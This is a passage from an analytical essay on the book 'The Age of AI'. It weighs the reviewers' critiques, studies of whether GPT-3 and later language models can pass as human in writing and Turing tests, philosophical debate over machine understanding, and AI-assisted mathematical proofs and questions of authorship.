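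Rotenberg responds to the book's use of the *Critique of Pure Reason* by citing Kant's essay "What is Enlightenment?", which made "Dare to know!" the motto of the Enlightenment and warned about guardians who impose their judgment on others. He finds it hard to imagine Kant welcoming a world run by opaque and unaccountable machines. The two works do not conflict, since someone can accept that human knowledge has limits and still refuse to let a guardian do the thinking. The essay adds the condition that people should judge for themselves whether to believe what AI finds. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher appear to share this concern, since they fear in chapter 7 that patterns found by AI may become an orthodoxy and reduce people's capacity for "skeptical inquiry".

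Rotenberg also asks whether the age of AI would be a step beyond the Age of Reason or a step back to an age of faith. Galileo's telescope challenged the established order, but Rotenberg thinks AI strengthens one, because an "AI priesthood" expects everyone else to accept its predictions and may treat doubters as heretics. The history is more complicated, since Galileo named the moons of Jupiter after the ruling Medici family and took a post at their court. The more important difference is how far outsiders can check the claims. Anyone with a good enough telescope could look for the moons. GPT-3 could be checked only in part. Roose could try it out on his own review and publish its failures, but he couldn't inspect the training that had produced them, and OpenAI controlled access to the model.

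In a 2018 essay, Kissinger warned that AI would make mistakes faster and on a larger scale than humans do. Rotenberg regrets that this sentiment is "nowhere to be found" in the book. Henwood calls that mostly true, but finds that Kissinger's gloom occasionally surfaces. The Economist's reviewer thinks the book substantiates the 2018 essay. Rotenberg is wrong about the warning about mistakes, since Kissinger and colleagues write that trading algorithms, which react faster than the best trader, occasionally miscalculate "potentially far beyond the worst human error".

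### The authors' advice and their authority

Both admirers and critics found the book vague about what to do. Nye called the proposal for a national commission wise but wished the authors had explained how to achieve its aims. The Economist's reviewer noted that they call for a partnership between people and machines but don't say how to bring it about. Roose pointed out that they propose restricting the use of AI in developing biological weapons without explaining how to do it or who might stand in the way. Nye himself suggested that the strictness of regulation should depend on the risk, so that AI that drives cars gets closer oversight than AI that runs an entertainment platform.

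The reviewers disagreed about how much weight to give the authors' reputations. The Economist's reviewer thought that their prediction of "a new epoch" might sound like hyperbole from a coder, but "coming from authors of this pedigree, it ought to be taken seriously". The authors' backgrounds left Roose puzzled about why the book existed at all. Kissinger was not an AI practitioner and had sat on the board of Theranos, the failed blood-testing company. Schmidt was busy seeking military contracts for technology companies, and Roose could not tell how much Huttenlocher, the one clear expert, had written. Henwood mentioned that Schmidt still owned about 1 percent of Google's stock, and Rotenberg mentioned that Schmidt had criticized the European Union's attempt to make AI transparent.

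These interests are a reason to check the argument, but they don't refute it. The authors' credentials don't make checking unnecessary either, especially when the authors themselves worry about people accepting conclusions whose grounds they cannot examine. Four of the reviewers mention GPT-3, and Nye and Roose tried it themselves, but none of the four examined the letter to the philosophers, the sample of GPT-3's writing included in the book.

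## Whether GPT-3's writing supports the conclusions

The letter to the philosophers is weak evidence of how well GPT-3 could pass for a person, since someone probably picked it from several attempts. Better evidence existed before *The Age of AI* came out. For the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI asked readers to tell human-written news articles from ones generated by language models. *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) summarizes the results, saying that readers did moderately well with the smaller models but scored close to chance with the largest version of GPT-3.

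In 2021 Clark and colleagues ran a similar test with stories, news articles and recipes, using 130 participants for each combination of text type and model. They trimmed and formatted GPT-3's texts but made no other changes. Participants were right 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, and the most effective training did not raise their accuracy above 57 percent.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher could therefore have cited good evidence that most readers could not tell a short passage by GPT-3 from one by a person. But recipes and short news stories follow set patterns, and the participants were not experts in what they were reading.

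### An imitation of a philosopher

Schwitzgebel and colleagues set GPT-3 a harder task. In March 2022 they fine-tuned it on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They then asked both Dennett and the model ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God. The prompt contained only the question and the labels "Interviewer" and "Dennett". They kept four of the model's answers to each question without selecting for quality, but they rejected answers that were too short. For one question, they needed 22 attempts to get four usable answers.

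Participants had to pick out Dennett's answer from five, the other four of which were the model's, so guessing would give a score of 20 percent. The 25 experts on Dennett's work averaged 51 percent, although the researchers had expected at least 80. Readers of Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog scored 48 percent. A third group of 98 people with university degrees, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, were asked to find the answer by "the actual human philosopher". They scored 24 percent, which was not significantly better than chance.

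If experts guessed at random among the five answers whenever they didn't recognize Dennett's, a score of 51 percent means they recognized it only about 39 percent of the time (0.39 + 0.61/5 ≈ 0.51). Some of that success may have come from Dennett's use of first names. The experts did best on the questions about David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, whom he called "Dave" and "Jerry" while the model generally used their surnames. On the question of whether a robot could have beliefs, eleven experts chose the same machine answer and only five chose Dennett's.

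This is much better evidence about GPT-3's prose than the letter, because it involved expert readers and no selection for quality. But it is limited, because the answers were no longer than 146 words and the model had extra training on Dennett's writing. The answers were also unreliable about Dennett himself. One had him still working on *Freedom Evolves*, a book he had published in 2003.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues emphasize that their experiment was not a Turing test, because participants could not ask follow-up questions. They assume that the experts would have reliably identified the model in a proper Turing test.

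### Live questioning

Turing's standard for his test was whether a questioner exchanging typed messages with a person and a machine would mistake one for the other as often as a questioner trying to tell a woman from a man pretending to be a woman. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that his better-known figure, a 70 percent chance of a correct identification after five minutes, was a prediction for about the year 2000, not the pass mark.

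GPT-3 did not meet this standard. In July 2020 Kevin Lacker asked it how many bonks are in a quoit, and it answered three. It also told him that the New York Yankees had won the 2023 World Series. C. J. Blunt discusses these answers in *Imitating Imitation* and notes that GPT-3 would often reject nonsense if the prompt gave examples of this, but agrees that it failed the test as a chatbot. Chalmers had written (in Zimmermann and colleagues) that GPT-3 seemed closer to passing than any earlier system, but that this did not mean it was close.

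Later models did pass the Turing test. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported five-minute tests in which each questioner chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen. The final version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), covers 1,023 such tests, with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to act as an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, questioners took it for the human 73 percent of the time, significantly more often than they chose the real person. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions, reached 56 percent, which was not significantly different from chance when the two groups were combined.

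The persona made a large difference. Without it, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 percent and did not do significantly better than ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen had chosen the persona after trying five prompts on seven models. That is a kind of selection, but they made it before the games that counted and did not discard bad conversations afterwards. As with the letter, the model kept up a role that a person had written.

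Jones and Bergen also ran a fifteen-minute version, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. According to figures in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025), questioners took GPT-5 for the human in 59 percent of games and LLaMa in 56 percent.

Temtsin and colleagues followed Turing's instructions more closely and got a very different result. They set no time limit and also ran the game in which a man imitates a woman. Questioners identified the computer in 36 of 37 games, but told the man from the woman in only 16 of 37. The computer was GPT-4-Turbo, an older model than GPT-4.5, and its instructions called for formal language without slang. The researchers suggest that short time limits may explain other teams' positive results, but in their own data the length of a game had no significant effect on accuracy. The choice of model and prompt may explain more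 of the difference. Questioners facing GPT-4.5 with its persona identified the person only 27 percent of the time, well below the 43 percent of games in which Temtsin and colleagues' questioners told the man from the woman.

A model also passed in Finnish, although the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. Speech is still harder to imitate, at least for the systems tested in *Human or Machine?* (2026). Listeners judged the best of them human 38 percent of the time, compared with 70 to 87 percent for human speakers.

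The statement in *The Age of AI* (2021) that GPT-3 met Turing's standard was therefore wrong, but later models met a version of it within four years. GPT-3 was already good enough to pass as a human writer in short passages when readers couldn't ask it questions.

### Words without understanding

Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the Turing test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He thinks GPT-4.5 won partly by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and that this is not the sort of intelligence Turing had in mind. If a machine can pass the test without understanding anything, it is less clear why its success should change how people see themselves.

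Tobias Rees, a philosopher and anthropologist, argues in *Non-Human Words* (2022) that the modern division between humans and everything else cannot survive GPT-3. He goes back to Descartes, who held that even the dullest person can arrange words to convey a thought, while no animal or machine can, and who saw language as the sign of reason. Rees calls GPT-3 the undoing of "the up-until-now exclusive link between humans and words". He compares it with the work of the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who studied language as a system with its own internal logic, apart from whoever is speaking. On this view, a machine that learns the system can take part in language.

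The linguist Emily Bender objects that a language model receives only the form of language, such as marks on a page, and so has no way to learn meaning, which is a relation between those forms and something outside language. Rees replies that this idea of language is little more than a century old. Plato and Aristotle thought that words gave access to an eternal order, and Hobbes thought they were tools for naming and ordering things.

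This history shows that people have understood language differently, but it doesn't show that Bender is wrong, because a recent idea can still be correct. If Descartes took fluent language as a sign of reason and a machine like GPT-3 can produce it without reasoning, another reading is that he chose a bad sign. Humans could still be the only ones who reason, though they would need some other way to show it.

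Shannon Vallor takes roughly this view in Zimmermann and colleagues. "Understanding is not an act but a labor," she writes, by which she means the lifelong social work of building and repairing the connections that tie a person to other people, things and places. GPT-3 started afresh with each prompt and had no such history. She argues that it therefore wasn't trying to work out a position that would stand up to questions, which is why it reversed itself in the essay on AI consciousness. Vallor predicted that a more powerful version would fail in the same way.

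Chalmers was more impressed, and saw "hints of general intelligence" in GPT-3. His evidence was the range of things it could do without special training, such as writing computer programs, playing chess, if not very well, and solving letter puzzles. Given that abc becomes abd, for example, it gave the sensible answer that iijjkk becomes iijjll. Chalmers thought that training on the statistics of text might be a "mindless path" to general intelligence, because predicting text very well requires some general abilities. He left open whether GPT-3 understood what it wrote. He called that "the big question", and expected that answering it would require splitting the concept of understanding into several.

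Blunt's essay is a reply to Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti, who based their comparison of GPT-3 to an old typewriter partly on three tests of their own, in mathematics, meaning and ethics. In the mathematics test, GPT-3 solved x + 4 = 10 but gave 50000 as the solution to x + 40000 = 100000. Blunt points out that OpenAI had already measured this weakness with large numbers, and had also found that GPT-3 got 94.2 percent of three-digit subtractions right. Only 2 of the 2,000 problems appeared with an answer in its training text, so it had learned something more general than a list of answers. A model with 13 billion parameters got only about 10 percent of three-digit problems right.

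For the test of meaning, Floridi and Chiriatti asked how many feet fit in a shoe, and GPT-3 continued with a silly conversation between a man and a boy. Blunt noticed that their prompt ended with a stray closing quotation mark. This made the prompt look like a line from a story, which GPT-3 continued. Floridi and Chiriatti also didn't report how many times they ran the prompt.

Blunt shows that the tests were poor, but not that GPT-3 understood language. He also found that the much weaker GPT-2 would give the correct answer, "One", after a prompt in which every answer was "One". Correct answers can therefore be as unreliable as wrong ones for judging whether a model understands language.

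Floridi and Chiriatti make a better point when they note that no one can tell by looking at a mown lawn whether a robot or a person mowed it. A machine can match a human result without working as a human does. This does little to weaken the argument about identity in "The Age of AI", which depends only on the results. But people who, like Vallor, value reason because it involves understanding need not give up that view because of GPT-3.

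### From prose to proofs

The book's GPT-3 example, unlike those of AlphaZero and halicin, contains no discovery. The model had learned from human writing, and Regina Rini, another philosopher in Zimmermann and colleagues, wrote that when GPT-3 speaks, "it is only us speaking".

GPT-3 did not simply copy, however. When Schwitzgebel and colleagues compared the 3,240 words of their model's answers with Dennett's works, they found only 21 matching strings of six or more words, mostly stock phrases such as "to fall into the trap of". The answers were new text, but not necessarily new knowledge. Similarly, GPT-3 solved subtraction problems it had not memorized, but any schoolchild could check the results.

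By 2023 Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher expected more from language models. They wrote in The Wall Street Journal that breakthroughs in traditional scientific problems had "become probable", and they were right. They also wrote that the truth of generative AI would have to be justified by "entirely different methods" from those of Enlightenment science, and might never be as absolute. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are a good test of this, because a proof is supposed to provide absolute truth.

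In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks.

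This contradicts the idea that AI's results can't be checked step by step. Lean applies ordinary rules of logic, so even the method of justification is not entirely different. But the authors also said that each step of Enlightenment knowledge could be taught as well as tested, and the proof gives them some support on teaching, because people can be certain that the theorem is true before anyone understands all of the reasons. Someone who read one line of the proof every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about sixteen years to finish it.

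That may be temporary. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) describes checks of a version with only 76,000 lines, which the same reader could finish in under a month. People have a much better chance of understanding a shorter proof, though reading it is not the same as understanding it. Alpöge also guided the approach until, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

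The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, also from November 2026, fits the book's claim much less well, because here AI added to human understanding as well as to human knowledge. The theorem shows that, for yes-or-no questions, quantum computers cannot get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers on most random inputs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026), a research system run by the startup Physical Superintelligence on an unreleased Anthropic model found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean has checked this proof too, but Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts have also gone through it and understood it.

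Nobody can fully explain how the model came up with the argument, and in that sense the process is as mysterious as *The Age of AI* says. But mathematicians can't always explain where their own ideas come from either, and they judge a proof by whether its steps follow. The book's claim holds up better outside mathematics, as with halicin, where the model made a prediction without giving an argument.

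The proofs also count against part of Vallor's argument. She expected GPT-3's successors to share its inability to maintain a coherent position, but a long proof requires every step to be consistent with the others. The proofs do not settle whether Claude has understanding in her fuller sense, which involves a shared life with other people. They also do not show that predicting text is enough to produce discoveries, since developers have added other kinds of training since GPT-3.

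### Who signs the paper

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page mathematics paper signed by Claude. It settles the invariant subspace problem, the question of whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. The paper gives a counterexample, so the answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks.

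Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher asked in 2021 whether a prize should go to an AI or to its human inventors, and this paper makes the question much less hypothetical than GPT-3's prose did. Claude has a strong claim to authorship if an author is whoever found the argument. But an author also answers for the work, and the researchers who confirmed the proof did part of that. The signature doesn't settle who the author is, because Anthropic decided to put it there.

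The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, authors may use AI, but each submission needs a video in which one of its human authors explains the work. This makes explaining a result part of being its author, however much of the work AI did. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for the two previous editions.

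The standard may be looser in art. Dennett suggested to Schwitzgebel and colleagues that a composer or artist could generate many outputs, choose the most promising, edit them lightly and reasonably present the result as original work. By that standard, the person who prompted GPT-3 and chose the letter to the philosophers has a better claim to be the letter's author than GPT-3 does.
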